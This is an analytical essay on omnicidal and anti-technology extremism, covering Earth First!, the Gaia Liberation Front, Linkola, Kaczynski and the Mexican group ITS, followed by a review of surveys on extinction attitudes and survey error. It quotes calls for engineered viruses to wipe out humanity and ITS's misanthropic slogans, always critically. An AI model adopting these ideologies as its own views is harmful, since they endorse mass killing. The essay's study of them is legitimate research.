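Earth First!, an American direct-action network founded in 1980, became known for blocking logging and damaging machinery. In 1989 its journal printed an "urgent" appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote it as an example of extreme environmentalism, without naming a writer. The appeal reads like black humour. The writer calls our species "Homo shiticus" and mocks people who distrust technology by worrying that a plague which also harmed other animals would be "just another technological fix". The appeal is poor evidence of a plan, though the humour doesn't show that the writer was harmless.

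Two years later the *San Francisco Examiner* ran a story in which a former CIA agent claimed that Earth First! had secret cells of scientists working on such a virus. In *Why I Hate The Corporate Press*, the Earth First! organiser Judi Bari (1991) points out that the agent offered no proof, and that the only document in the story was an anonymous letter from a 1984 issue of the Earth First! journal. She argued that Earth First! was no more responsible for every "screwball" who wrote to its journal than the *Examiner* was for its own letters, and denied that activists wanted to eliminate humans. Her rebuttal of the alleged plot is convincing. She also suggested that someone must have searched ten years of small print to find this one letter, but the 1989 appeal was a separate item, so the journal had printed the idea at least twice.

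Two other statements, both reproduced on the environmental website of the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW) union, are harder to excuse as jokes. Dave Foreman, a co-founder of Earth First!, told an interviewer that the best response to the famine in Ethiopia was to let nature find its balance and let people starve. He later expressed regret for the remark. In 1987 a columnist who signed as "Miss Ann Thropy" welcomed AIDS because it killed people and spared animals, and wrote that if there were no such epidemic, "radical ecologists would have to invent one". Neither called for killing, but both treated the deaths of very large numbers of people, mostly poor or already despised, as a benefit.

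Other radicals objected quickly. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin attacked deep ecology in *Social Ecology versus Deep Ecology* (1987). He argued that environmental destruction comes from hierarchy and capitalism, so blaming "humanity" makes the poor as guilty as the people who profit from exploiting them. The Detroit anarchist paper Fifth Estate supported much of what Earth First! did, and some of its writers joined protests against the US Forest Service. But it condemned calls to close the border to Hispanic immigrants and the cheering of AIDS, and warned that the movement could end in "right-wing reaction". Some Earth First! members defended themselves in print, and others left. Lee's *Earth First!*, a history that draws on interviews with members, describes a split around 1990 between Foreman's circle, who cared above all about saving wild species, and activists such as Bari, who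 also wanted social justice.

In *Accelerating Population Pressure or Overpopulation?*, written in 1997, Naess (2005) complains that Europeans had used Foreman's words, and some he may never have said, to portray deep ecology as fascist. The French writer Luc Ferry had made that case in a widely read book. Naess stopped using the word "overpopulation" and wrote of "accelerating population pressure" instead. Not all of Naess's critics agreed with Ferry. *The Dream of the Biocentric Community and the Structure of Utopias* finds Naess's vision "by no means 'fascist'", and the foreword to a collection of Fifth Estate essays against deep ecology acknowledges that Naess himself had little sympathy for misanthropy.

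Unlike deep ecologists, the Gaia Liberation Front excluded humans from the nature it valued. Its manifesto, which circulated in the 1990s under the pseudonym of a "spokesorganism", Geophilus, describes humankind as an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer" that has to go. Geophilus wanted engineered diseases to wipe out humanity, so this text, unlike Knight's, openly calls for omnicide.

It is unclear how seriously Geophilus meant the manifesto. Its subtitle is "A Modest Proposal", after the satire in which Jonathan Swift suggested that poor Irish families sell their children as food, and it circulated through Korda's church. The World Religions and Spirituality Project calls the group "amorphous", and it has carried out no known attacks. Swift expected his readers to recoil from his proposal and see the cruelty behind it, but Geophilus offers no better course, and a reader who already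 hates people could accept the argument as it stands.

Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and essayist who died in 2020, said in earnest that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitation "if it meant millions of people would die" (quoted in Kallenborn and Ackerman). He compared the world to a sinking ship with one overcrowded lifeboat, and thought people who respected life would cut off the hands of those trying to climb in. He wanted an authoritarian state to ration births and consumption.

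Linkola accepted mass killing to make humanity smaller, not to end it, although Kallenborn and Ackerman present him as an example of the belief that humankind, or at least civilisation, must be extinguished. The hundred million deaths in the quotation would leave almost 99% of humanity alive, his state would need citizens, and some passengers in his lifeboat survive. He was more a forerunner of eco-fascism than an extinctionist, and a far-right press published his essays in English. He also raised money to buy old Finnish forests and protect them from loggers.

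### Kaczynski's argument for collapse

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. In *The Communiques of Freedom Club*, he wrote as though he were a group and promised to stop killing if a national newspaper published his manuscript. The manuscript, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, appeared in 1995, and his brother recognised the ideas and contacted the FBI.

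Kaczynski starts with the psychological claim that people need what he calls the "power process", which means having goals that take real effort, reaching at least some of them, and pursuing them with some independence. He argues that staying alive met this need for most of history, but that industrial society now meets physical needs in exchange for little more than obedience. People therefore turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport or scientific careers, and many become bored and depressed.

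He then argues that reform cannot fix this. A complex system works only if people behave in certain ways, so it changes them to suit its needs instead of adapting to theirs. People also cannot keep the good technologies and discard the bad. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing, which in turn require an entire industrial economy. Technologies that begin as a choice also tend to become compulsory. The first cars took no freedom from people who preferred to walk, but cities grew around the car until many residents could no longer manage without one. Kaczynski expects the same with intelligent machines, on which people might come to depend so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. He concludes that a revolution should aim to destroy the technological basis of society, not to change who governs.

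Kaczynski acknowledged that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He gave three justifications for hastening it. First, he argued that the system would probably break down anyway, and that since the disaster gets worse as the system grows, an early collapse might kill fewer people than a late one. Second, he considered freedom and dignity more important than a long life without pain. Third, he thought nobody could be sure that people would suffer less if the system survived.

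The second justification has the same fault as the arguments for killing in the previous section. Kaczynski may value freedom above a long life for himself, but he was choosing for billions of people who would mostly choose differently. The first justification is stronger, because hastening an unavoidable disaster to make it smaller may save lives. But it fails if the disaster is avoidable, and Kaczynski does little in the manifesto to prove that it isn't.

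He tried to supply the proof in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2015), which he wrote in prison. Its central idea is the "self-propagating system", anything that promotes its own survival and growth, such as a state, a company or a political movement. These systems compete, and those that grab power now, whatever the later consequences, defeat those that hold back. In earlier times, those that failed ruined only their own region. Modern transport and communications have linked the world, so a few global rivals can now exhaust the whole planet. He predicted that they would leave it dead, with perhaps only the simplest organisms surviving. By this reasoning, the collapse of the technological system would save humanity from extinction.

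Kaczynski was right that competition discourages restraint, but his argument fails because competition doesn't always punish restraint. Rival governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and none of them fell behind as a result.

Kaczynski accepted that enormous numbers of people would die, but the death of everyone would have defeated his aim. His ideal was "wild nature", in which he included human nature, and he wanted people to live in small groups that controlled their own affairs. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe him as content to send humanity back to the Stone Age. This slightly overstates his position, since he assumed in his manifesto that villages would keep the crafts they could practise without outside help.

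Kaczynski also did not expect bombings alone to destroy the industrial system. According to the manifesto, revolutionaries cannot bring the system down unless its own problems have already weakened it. Until then, their task is to spread the ideology and increase social stress. Kaczynski's letters describe the bombings in those terms, as a way to draw attention and encourage others who hated industry. Some months before the manifesto appeared, the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy had assumed otherwise, telling the Los Angeles Times (1995) it was amazing that the bomber thought isolated attacks could destroy worldwide industry.

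### Three kinds of enemy of technology

Those others now include people who agree with him about little except technology. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) describes anti-technology extremism as a flexible current of thought that runs through three milieus: eco-extremists; insurrectionary anarchists, who reject all authority and favour immediate attacks over building organisations; and eco-fascists, who combine ecology with white supremacy.

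| Milieu | Why they oppose technology | Whom or what they attack | What they want afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchists | Elites use it to build a "prison-society" | Infrastructure, research centres and technology companies, usually without killing | Freedom for individuals and for nature |
| Eco-extremists | It is at war with Wild Nature | Anything that represents civilisation, including bystanders | No better future, only revenge for nature |
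| Eco-fascists | It cuts the white race off from its land | Non-white people, "race traitors" and infrastructure | A racially pure nation in harmony with nature |

Lubrano finds four beliefs that all three share. They see technology as a single "megamachine" that has absorbed human beings as parts, so destroying one piece is not enough. They want to preserve nature and humanity, as each of them understands those words. They expect an apocalypse soon. They favour leaderless action by individuals or small cells to speed up the collapse. Kaczynski influences all three, and his influence extends beyond the people who carry out attacks. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that Italian police arrested a man in Rome that April on suspicion of planning terrorism under Kaczynski's influence, and that the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

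The scheme explains why people with incompatible politics attack similar targets, but it is less helpful for identifying who would want humanity to end. Anarchists and eco-fascists both fight on behalf of people, even if eco-fascists mean only white people, and both imagine survivors. Eco-extremists fit the second shared belief badly, since some of them have declared war on the human race. Lubrano also calls their apocalypse "puzzling". They claim no interest in revolution, yet they believe that civilisation is destroying itself and that they are helping nature to complete the destruction.

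Lubrano also warns against treating criticism of technology as extremism. Lubrano (2026) notes in *A Silent Escalation* that AI has become a main focus of anti-technology anger, but that much of the opposition to data centres is peaceful and concerns their social and environmental harms. Some people who want to dismantle the whole technological system use only legal or non-violent means. In 2025, Lubrano judged even the violent ones to be a fringe movement unlikely to threaten society's existence.

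### How ITS came to hate humans

Most eco-extremist doctrine comes from one Mexican group, Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS), whose name means roughly "individualists tending toward the wild". In *On the margins of terrorist propaganda*, Torres-Soriano (2026) examined all the group's known publications from 2011 to 2020, including at least 100 numbered communiqués, two magazines and 18 longer texts. Most of this material comes from "Enemy of Every Society", an online archive run by sympathisers. Torres-Soriano checked the archive's compilations against individual communiqués and found that they overlapped heavily, which suggests that little is missing.

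Torres-Soriano used inductive thematic analysis, reading the texts for recurring themes instead of sorting them into categories chosen beforehand, and tracked those themes year by year. This suits a group whose beliefs changed quickly. But the method depends on one reader's judgement, and people close to ITS edited the compilations. The texts show what ITS wanted readers to think, which may differ from what its members believed.

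ITS appeared in 2011, when Mexico's war on drug cartels had killed tens of thousands of people, and mining and urban growth were displacing rural communities. In its first communiqués, the group attacked the "techno-industrial system" in language like Kaczynski's, and it sent parcel bombs to academics, as he had. Its members posted on anarchist websites and hoped for anarchist support.

Within a year, in its sixth communiqué (2012), ITS criticised its own earlier statements and dropped the ideas of equality, solidarity and revolution. It also dismissed animal liberation as "sentimentality". In 2014 it joined about a dozen small groups to form Wild Reaction, which blamed environmental damage on Western colonisation and praised indigenous ways of life. The alliance lasted about a year, after which ITS took back its name and began to describe attacks as offerings to a pagan, chaotic nature.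 In 2017 its slogan was "War against civilization, the human race, and progress!"

Torres-Soriano describes the ideology of Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS) as a set of borrowed ideas with the concern for people removed. ITS kept the anarchist individualists' contempt for conventional morality but abandoned their hope of liberation, and it kept the primitivists' love of wildness but not their belief that people could live as equals again outside civilisation.

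The same process explains how ITS got from Kaczynski to misanthropy. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industry so that people could be free. Once ITS gave up on revolution, destroying industry no longer served that goal, and ITS had to justify the attacks as ends in themselves. Without a better society to protect, its members had no reason to spare bystanders. They also regarded everyone who lives a modern life as part of the system, so they could treat anyone as guilty. ITS first attacked scientists, then boasted of harming bus passengers, churchgoers and passers-by.

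By 2019 ITS's writers were stating without qualification that "we find the human despicable". Some of the texts are most contemptuous of the "hypercivilised", people whom technology has reduced to cogs, and ITS admired the indigenous warriors who fought the Spanish. This could mean that it hated a way of life rather than the species, though almost everyone alive today would count as hypercivilised.

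This hatred still does not amount to a plan to end humanity. ITS's writers said they did not seek any change and promised only to do as much damage as they could. They expected civilisation to destroy itself. An efilist, as Argentino pointed out, acts from a duty, whereas ITS celebrated the attack itself. The goals of Kaczynski's followers depend on people surviving, but ITS's doctrine is dangerous because nothing in it would have given members a reason to refuse a weapon that killed everyone.

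### Propaganda that does not try to persuade

Terrorists usually publish statements to win supporters, frighten opponents or make demands. Torres-Soriano concludes that ITS stopped doing this and used its texts to display hatred and confirm its members' identity as enemies of everyone. The group called the word "terrorist" a compliment. In one communiqué, it told readers that it did not want their approval and wrote, "we seek your horror".

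Torres-Soriano thinks this makes the usual methods of preventing extremism ineffective, because they rely on offering recruits a better argument or discrediting the cause. Adherents are proud of being hated, so they are difficult to discredit.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the study's title suggests. ITS gave up on persuading the public, but it was still looking for imitators. It circulated material in Spanish, English and Portuguese, and kept its blog online by moving it from server to server. It signed communiqués with the names of many cells, such as "Mystic Forest Horde", which made a small network look large. By 2019 it was claiming a presence in eight countries, from Chile to Greece, although no evidence shows a formal structure connecting them. People who don't care about an audience seldom go to this trouble. Torres-Soriano partly accepts this, and compares the propaganda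 to a filter that repels nearly everyone and keeps a few fanatics. Whether ITS found many imitators is unknown, and Torres-Soriano suggests interviewing former sympathisers to find out.

Its claims about violence need equal caution. ITS took credit for killings that police attributed to others, and Mexican authorities have accepted only a few of its claims. Lubrano attributes the 2011 killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico to ITS, but Torres-Soriano reports that police blamed common criminals for the murder of a researcher that ITS claimed that November, apparently the same case. Lubrano finds that the phenomenon has ebbed after 48 claimed attacks. The number of claimed attacks began to fall in 2018, though for a time propaganda continued at the same rate.

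### Rejection by anarchists and by Kaczynski

Kaczynski himself rejected ITS. In a 2012 letter to the group, he called its idea of revolution naive and criticized its knowledge of how past social movements had succeeded. As Torres-Soriano reports it, he objected to the group's strategy, not to sending bombs to academics, which he had done himself. Two other critics who shared much of his outlook, and who signed as UR and AC, attacked ITS's reasoning in the same period, and ITS replied to them in its sixth communiqué. Kaczynski's camp wanted a disciplined movement with one clear goal, and ITS responded by giving up on having a goal.

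From about 2016, anarchist websites and collectives campaigned persistently against ITS on moral grounds, especially over its attacks on random civilians. One essay declared in its title that there is nothing anarchist in eco-fascism, and in 2018 anarchists in Indonesia and elsewhere issued a joint statement calling on others to "seek and destroy" eco-extremism. Some accused ITS of working for the state. The large anarchist news sites stopped publishing its communiqués. ITS replied, "We are NOT anarchists!", and accused its critics of moralism and humanism.

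Torres-Soriano thinks this isolation probably made ITS's later writing harsher. That is plausible for the period after 2016, but the rejection can't have caused the turn to misanthropy, because ITS had renounced solidarity and revolution four years earlier. The campaign did cut the group off from the readers most likely to have joined it. In 2018 ITS praised Mark Conditt, whose parcel bomb attacks had killed people in Austin, Texas, and had no known connection with ecology or technology.

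## Surveys of how many people hold these views

The writings of antinatalists, ecologists and eco-extremists don't establish how many people agree with them. No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of any country whether they want humanity to end and would accept killing to bring that about. When a reader asked David Althaus, co-author of a 2020 essay on malevolent people in power, whether anyone had tried to count omnicidal people, he knew of no estimate. None seems to have appeared since. Althaus was less interested in omnicidal people than in tyrants such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who did not want to destroy the world, because people like these tyrants are probably much more common.

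Émile Torres has come closest to asking about extinction directly. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction*, Torres invited philosophers and students to answer about 50 questions, including whether "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good". Torres does not seem to have published the results. One reader pointed out that the statement could mean that such a world would be better than nothing at all or better than a world with people in it. Another chose "neither agree nor disagree" for perhaps most of the questions, saying that answering them required predictions about the far future that nobody can make. Volunteers for a 15-minute survey about extinction are also likely to be more interested in the subject than other philosophers.

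To measure extinction intent, a researcher would have to ask respondents whether human extinction would be good, whether killing people to cause it would be acceptable, and whether they would take part. Existing surveys include questions similar to the first but very few like the other two.

### How bad people think extinction would be

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In the first study, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be "bad" rather than "not bad".

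The other 22%, or 40 people, called extinction "not bad", but that answer also fits people who don't care and people who think nobody would be left to mind, so it doesn't show that they are extinctionists. The full sample also rated how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, from 1 to 7, and the average was 6.01. If all 40 had chosen 1 and everyone else 7, the average would have been only 5.7, so at least some of the 40 still wanted to prevent extinction.

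Respondents who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. This fits the philosophical dispute, since extinctionists tend to expect a future full of misery or destruction.

In later studies, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Of the 257 British participants who saw this plain version, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst. The other 17% could include people who would prefer total extinction to a ruined world with survivors. But 10% of the people who ranked the same outcomes for zebras also gave a different order, as did 3 of 31 people recruited because they considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Those three are unlikely to have wanted everyone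 dead, and a simpler explanation is that some people in every group misread the task.

Among Oxford students, 34% departed from the expected order in the plain version, but only 15% did so when told that survivors would eventually enjoy a world without war, crime or sadness. Misreading therefore doesn't explain every departure, and some of these students may have been judging whether humanity's future was worth having.

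Schubert and colleagues then asked the people who gave the expected ranking which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Parfit had posed the same question with slightly different numbers and correctly guessed that most people would choose the first difference. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second. When the researchers described a wonderful future, those shares rose to 77% and 67%. Most people apparently object to extinction because of the killing, which Benatar and most other philosophers who defend extinction also reject.

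### Fantasies of disaster

One statement on the Need for Chaos scale sounds much closer to extinction intent. It describes fantasising about a natural disaster "wiping out most of humanity" so that a small group can start again. Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put this and six other statements to 12,250 people in four countries in December 2018 and January 2019, and reported the results in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*. Another statement was that society "should be burned to the ground", and the last described an occasional urge to destroy beautiful things. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

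The researchers used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. It produced four groups.

| Group | Average answer on the disaster statement | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 1.30 | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | 3.48 | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | 3.70 | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | 6.09 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

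The High Chaos group agreed with nearly every statement, including the one about getting a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. Rebuilders mildly agreed that institutions were beyond repair but had little interest in destruction for its own sake. On average, they slightly disagreed with the disaster statement.

These figures do not mean that between 3% and 10% of people want humanity gone, because the statement only describes fantasising about a natural disaster that a small group survives to start again. An efilist should reject the statement, since the survivors would have children. A follower of Kaczynski, or an eco-fascist who expected to be among the survivors, could agree with it.

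The High Chaos group may also contain many people who were not paying attention. All seven statements are worded in the same direction, so anybody who ticked "strongly agree" for every one would land in the group. Its members' other answers in the United States look a little like that. Compared with the Low Chaos group, they agreed more that immigration should stop completely and that the death penalty is never justified, which is an unusual combination. They also rated themselves more likely to work for a political party, to join a lawful protest and to join an illegal one. People can hold all these views at once, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern. The pattern is less clear in the British answers. Arceneaux and colleagues treat High Chaos as a group of real nihilists and set aside only the Medium Chaos group, whose members tended to choose the middle of other scales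 too. In the US and UK, Medium Chaos respondents also tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously.

Later American surveys give similar results. In early 2025 YouGov put four of the statements, including the one about the disaster, to 1,600 Americans for the University of Delaware. Dannagal Young and Kevin Arceneaux, who designed the questions, wrote in Asia Times that fewer than 20% agreed strongly or somewhat with each statement. That limit also covers a statement about tearing down social institutions, so we can infer little from it about how many people agreed with the one about the disaster. *Mindset to gain* (Fitz, Stecula and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, of about 2,700 and 3,000 people, that used all seven statements. Just over a quarter of respondents strongly disagreed with every statement. People agreed most with the two about failing institutions and least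 with the one about destroying beautiful things, so much of what the scale measures is anger at politics.

### Looking forward to the apocalypse

Some people look forward to the end of the world for religious reasons. Matthew Billet and three other psychologists surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada on their beliefs about it. Nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans in the main survey thought the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that Evangelical Protestants and Muslims saw the end more positively than others, as a necessary step towards a better state, while nonreligious people did not see it positively.

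Seeing the end of the world as good is not the same as supporting human extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that some respondents take "the end of the world" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes followed by a utopia for the righteous. Like Aum Shinrikyo's followers and unlike efilists, people who hope for a restored Earth expect to be there afterwards. Their beliefs could still matter for safety. People who thought that God controls the end were less willing to support costly measures against global risks. Those who saw the end as good were more tolerant of these risks but also more willing to support extreme measures against them, which puzzled the researchers.

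The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) describes an earlier Ipsos poll in which one in seven people worldwide believed the end was near, and 8% expected it in December 2012, when the Mayan calendar reset. The article argues that people who profess such beliefs rarely act on them beyond posting on social media. If 8% of the world's people had truly expected to die that December, many would presumably have stopped working or saving money.

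### How many antinatalists there are

Antinatalism is easier to ask about than extinction, because people can agree that births are wrong without supporting violence. *Exploring Psychopathology in Antinatalist and Childfree Individuals* covers 492 British adults without children. The researchers classed 258 as childless, meaning they wanted children or were undecided, and 199 as childfree, meaning their reasons for not wanting children were personal, social or economic. They classed the other 35 (7%), whose reasons were moral or ethical, as antinatalists.

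That figure is probably too high for antinatalism in Benatar's sense. Somebody who thinks it wrong to have a child during a climate crisis also has a moral reason not to have one, but may think births were fine a century ago. The study recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded parents. The share among all British adults must be lower unless parents are as likely as non-parents to think having children is wrong.

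*Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* provides a stricter measure. The scale consists of the five statements that worked best together out of 22 drawn from the philosophical literature, and all five concern the general claim that creating people is wrong or harmful. The researchers gave them to 297 people on Prolific and 99 self-described antinatalists from Reddit. The antinatalists' average score was about 2.7 standard deviations above the Prolific group's. If the Prolific scores followed a bell curve, only about 3 in 1,000 people would agree with antinatalism as strongly as the average self-described antinatalist. This estimate is rough, because a sample of 297 should contain only about one such person and real scores often depart from a bell curve at the extremes. It is still a better guide than the 7%, because it compares ordinary people with antinatalists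 on the same questions.

Membership figures give little indication of how many people hold these views. Reddit banned its efilist group in 2025, so the group no longer has a subscriber count, and the count for Reddit's antinatalist forum is hard to interpret.

The researchers' experience on Reddit shows that a forum's subscriber count is a poor measure of how many people share its views. They received 351 entries through the antinatalism forum and kept 99. They excluded 132 entries from people who did not call themselves antinatalists, 68 that failed an attention check and 48 that looked like the work of bots. They also excluded 123 that arrived before they began using software to block repeat entries, a step they took after a rush of poor data in the first hour. Some entries failed on several counts. A £50 prize draw probably attracted people who only wanted the money, so the share of antinatalists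 among the forum's ordinary members may be higher than these figures suggest. But a forum also attracts opponents, journalists and the curious, and some subscribers never return.

A membership count can show that an idea has an audience, and a sudden rise may show that an event has drawn attention to it. But a count cannot show how many members accept the doctrine, and it misses believers who never join. It also doesn't measure attitudes to violence, which matter most here. The two groups that reject coercion most openly, Knight's movement and academic antinatalists, are also the easiest to find.

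### The psychology of people who agree with antinatalism

*What's up with anti-natalists* (Schönegger, 2021), a study that has hurt antinatalists' reputation, tested whether people with "dark triad" personality traits agree more with antinatalist arguments. These traits are Machiavellianism (cynical scheming for one's own advantage), narcissism, and psychopathy, which here means low empathy and little self-restraint in ordinary people, not a clinical diagnosis.

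Schönegger recruited 276 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, and excluded 82 who could not summarise an argument they had just read. The remaining 194 rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5. Two were a long and a short version of Benatar's asymmetry, the third was about the harm that humans do, and the fourth was that people who expect their children to be miserable should not have them. On average, participants disagreed with the first three and agreed slightly with the fourth, which many people who approve of having children would also accept.

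Combined agreement with the four statements correlated with psychopathy (0.62), depression (0.54), Machiavellianism (0.49) and narcissism (0.29). Depression statistically accounted for part of the link with psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Risk aversion made no difference, although Schönegger had suspected it might, because having a child means taking a risk on someone else's behalf.

He repeated the survey with 99 of the same people in spring 2020, after the pandemic had begun. Antinatalist views were still linked to psychopathy (0.50) and Machiavellianism (0.47), but no longer to narcissism. Overall agreement with antinatalism fell slightly, though the change was small enough to be due to chance.

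These correlations may be too high. In Schönegger's sample, the three dark traits were linked to one another much more strongly than usual. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism, for example, had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.58 in a review of 91 papers that he cites. Some participants may have agreed with most of what they read, which would also strengthen the link between dark traits and antinatalism. The depression questionnaire could add to the problem because half of its 20 questions are scored in reverse, so somebody who ticks the same box throughout always scores 50. The average score was about 41, so an inattentive person would appear unusually depressed. Schönegger's comprehension test should have removed the least attentive participants, but it probably missed some others.

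He told PsyPost, for its article *Dark triad personality traits are more common*, that the findings were preliminary because he had surveyed ordinary people and had not used a validated scale. The Short Antinatalism Scale was meant to provide one. In the study of 297 people on Prolific, agreement with antinatalism had a correlation of only −0.08 with affective empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, and no significant correlation with the ability to understand those feelings. Its correlation with life satisfaction was −0.20. The correlations with social conservatism (−0.43) and economic conservatism (−0.36) were stronger.

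Empathy is not the exact opposite of psychopathy, so the two studies do not contradict each other outright. But the better scale gives little support to the idea that people agree with antinatalism because they are callous. People who agree with it are more likely to be unhappy with their lives, and much more likely to be socially liberal. Neither study measured willingness to hurt people. Both tested the general public, whose mild agreement may have different causes from a committed antinatalist's conviction. The studies also cannot show whether depression leads people to antinatalism or the reverse.

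### Why surveys overcount rare views

Careless answers are a nuisance in most surveys, but they can ruin a survey about a rare view. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 wants humanity to end, and that 1 in 100 of everyone else says so by mistake, out of boredom or as a joke. A survey of 10,000 people would produce 1 true "yes" and about 100 false ones. The researchers would report that about 1% of people want humanity to end, roughly a hundred times the real figure.

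If 2% of respondents pay no attention and pick between "yes" and "no" at random, about 1% of all respondents will say "yes" by accident, and an error rate of that size is not unusually high. Fitz and colleagues removed 650 of the 3,463 people (19%) in their first survey for failing an attention check, and 51 of 3,100 in their second. On Prolific, between 1% and 2% of those who took the antinatalism survey failed such a check. Removing these people helps, but some careless respondents pass the check by luck, and people who are joking can pass it easily.

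A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of false answers. If one person in 10,000 holds the view and 1% of the others falsely say they do, a survey of a million people would produce 100 true reports and about 10,000 false ones. Researchers could subtract the false reports only if they knew the error rate almost exactly. If they believed it was 1% and it was really 1.1%, they would conclude that 11 people in 10,000 held the view, when only one did.

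Careless answers also distort the picture of who holds the view. With 100 careless people for each sincere one, a researcher who studied the "yes" group would mostly be describing careless people. In the survey by Arceneaux and colleagues, the Medium Chaos group was much larger among young people without degrees than among old people without degrees, and its members in the US and UK were prone to admit that they did not take surveys seriously. Any rare and shocking opinion may therefore appear to be held mostly by young people, even if it isn't.

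People who do want to kill everyone have good reasons to hide it or ignore surveys, so surveys miss some of them. When the view is this rare, the people missed are too few to offset those who falsely report holding it. If one of 10,000 respondents holds the view but hides it, and 1% of the others falsely claim it, the survey still reports about 100 believers, none of whom hold the view.

Asking several questions reduces the number of careless respondents who are wrongly counted as holding an extreme view. If 10,000 careless people each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of giving the extreme answer to each question, about 100 would give it to any one question, but only about 1 would give it to both of two questions. In practice the answers are not independent, because a person who ticks the right-hand box once tends to tick it again. Researchers therefore need questions on which careless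 people would contradict themselves, such as a statement that humanity should survive and a statement that it should not.

In an online survey on eternal punishment, screening out unreliable respondents greatly changed the results. Researchers asked people in China, the United States and other countries whether they would create a system that made deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever, and whether hell ought to be created if it did not exist. In the raw data from 2,980 people, a quarter of the Chinese respondents seemed to believe that at least 58% of humanity deserved this. The researchers then dropped people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave impossible birth years, among others. In the remaining sample of about 1,000, a quarter of the Chinese respondents thought that at least 10% of people deserved it.

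The researchers also counted only people who gave consistent answers, meaning that they endorsed hell, chose "forever" from 11 possible durations and applied it to at least 1% of people. Somebody clicking at random would seldom do all three. By this kind of count, between 16% and 19% of Chinese respondents and between 10% and 14% of Americans supported eternal punishment, and the results barely changed when careless respondents were included. Cruel opinions can thus be common, and the possibility of careless answers doesn't justify dismissing every disturbing result. If 10% of people hold a view, 10,000 respondents will yield 1,000 true answers and only about 90 false ones. However, people who want others to suffer forever are nearly the opposite of efilists, because they want suffering to continue, which requires victims to go on existing.

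### What people say and what they would do

Sincere people may also overstate what they would do. Fitz and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether people who express a willingness to break things on the Need for Chaos scale act on it. They cite Westwood and colleagues (2022) for evidence that surveys often exaggerate support for political violence when the questions are abstract or ambiguous. Somebody who agrees that "violence" is sometimes justified might be thinking of a scuffle at a protest when the researcher means murder.

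Fitz and colleagues tested how people with a high Need for Chaos choose when something specific is at stake. During the US budget disputes of 2023, they asked respondents to choose between two deals affecting 6 million jobs. One would save 2 million jobs for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 6 million and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Half of the respondents read the same deals described as job losses. As usual, about two-thirds of people took the certain option when the deals were described as saving jobs, and about 60% gambled when they were described as losing them.

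People with the highest scores were more willing to gamble when jobs could be saved, and about 20 percentage points less likely to gamble when the deals were about losing jobs. They seem to have paid attention to what they might gain or lose, whereas someone who simply wanted to destroy everything might be expected to gamble both times. The evidence is limited because few respondents had scores that high and the choice was imaginary. The experiment tested whether chaos-seekers respond to consequences, not whether they would do what they say.

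Questions about specific violence get much lower numbers than questions about burning society down. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a survey of 8,620 Americans, fewer than 2% thought it very or extremely likely that they would threaten someone with a gun in a situation where they thought force was justified for an important political aim, and fewer than 2% that they would shoot someone. Careless answers could produce numbers this small.

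Between May and September 2025, University of Michigan researchers surveyed 7,034 American adults about their personal experience rather than hypothetical situations, according to Fox 13 News' *About 19 million people in the US have thought about shooting someone*. Gizmodo's *Here's How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* reports that 7.3% had ever seriously thought about shooting another person, 3.3% had done so in the past year, and 0.6% had taken a gun to a particular place intending to shoot someone. The last figure is only about 42 respondents, so it too may include mistakes.

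Even if every answer was true, few of these people went on to kill. An estimated 8.7 million adults had thought about shooting someone in the past year. Gizmodo puts firearm deaths in 2024 at about 44,000, and Gavin, in *Thoughts don't kill people*, notes that self-harm accounts for over half of such deaths, so fewer than 22,000 people a year die because somebody else shot them. If a different one of the 8.7 million had committed each killing, at most about 1 in 400 of them would have killed someone. Brian Hicks, who led the study, uses the same figures to make the opposite point, that so many people have these thoughts that the small proportion who act still cause tens of thousands of deaths and injuries each year.

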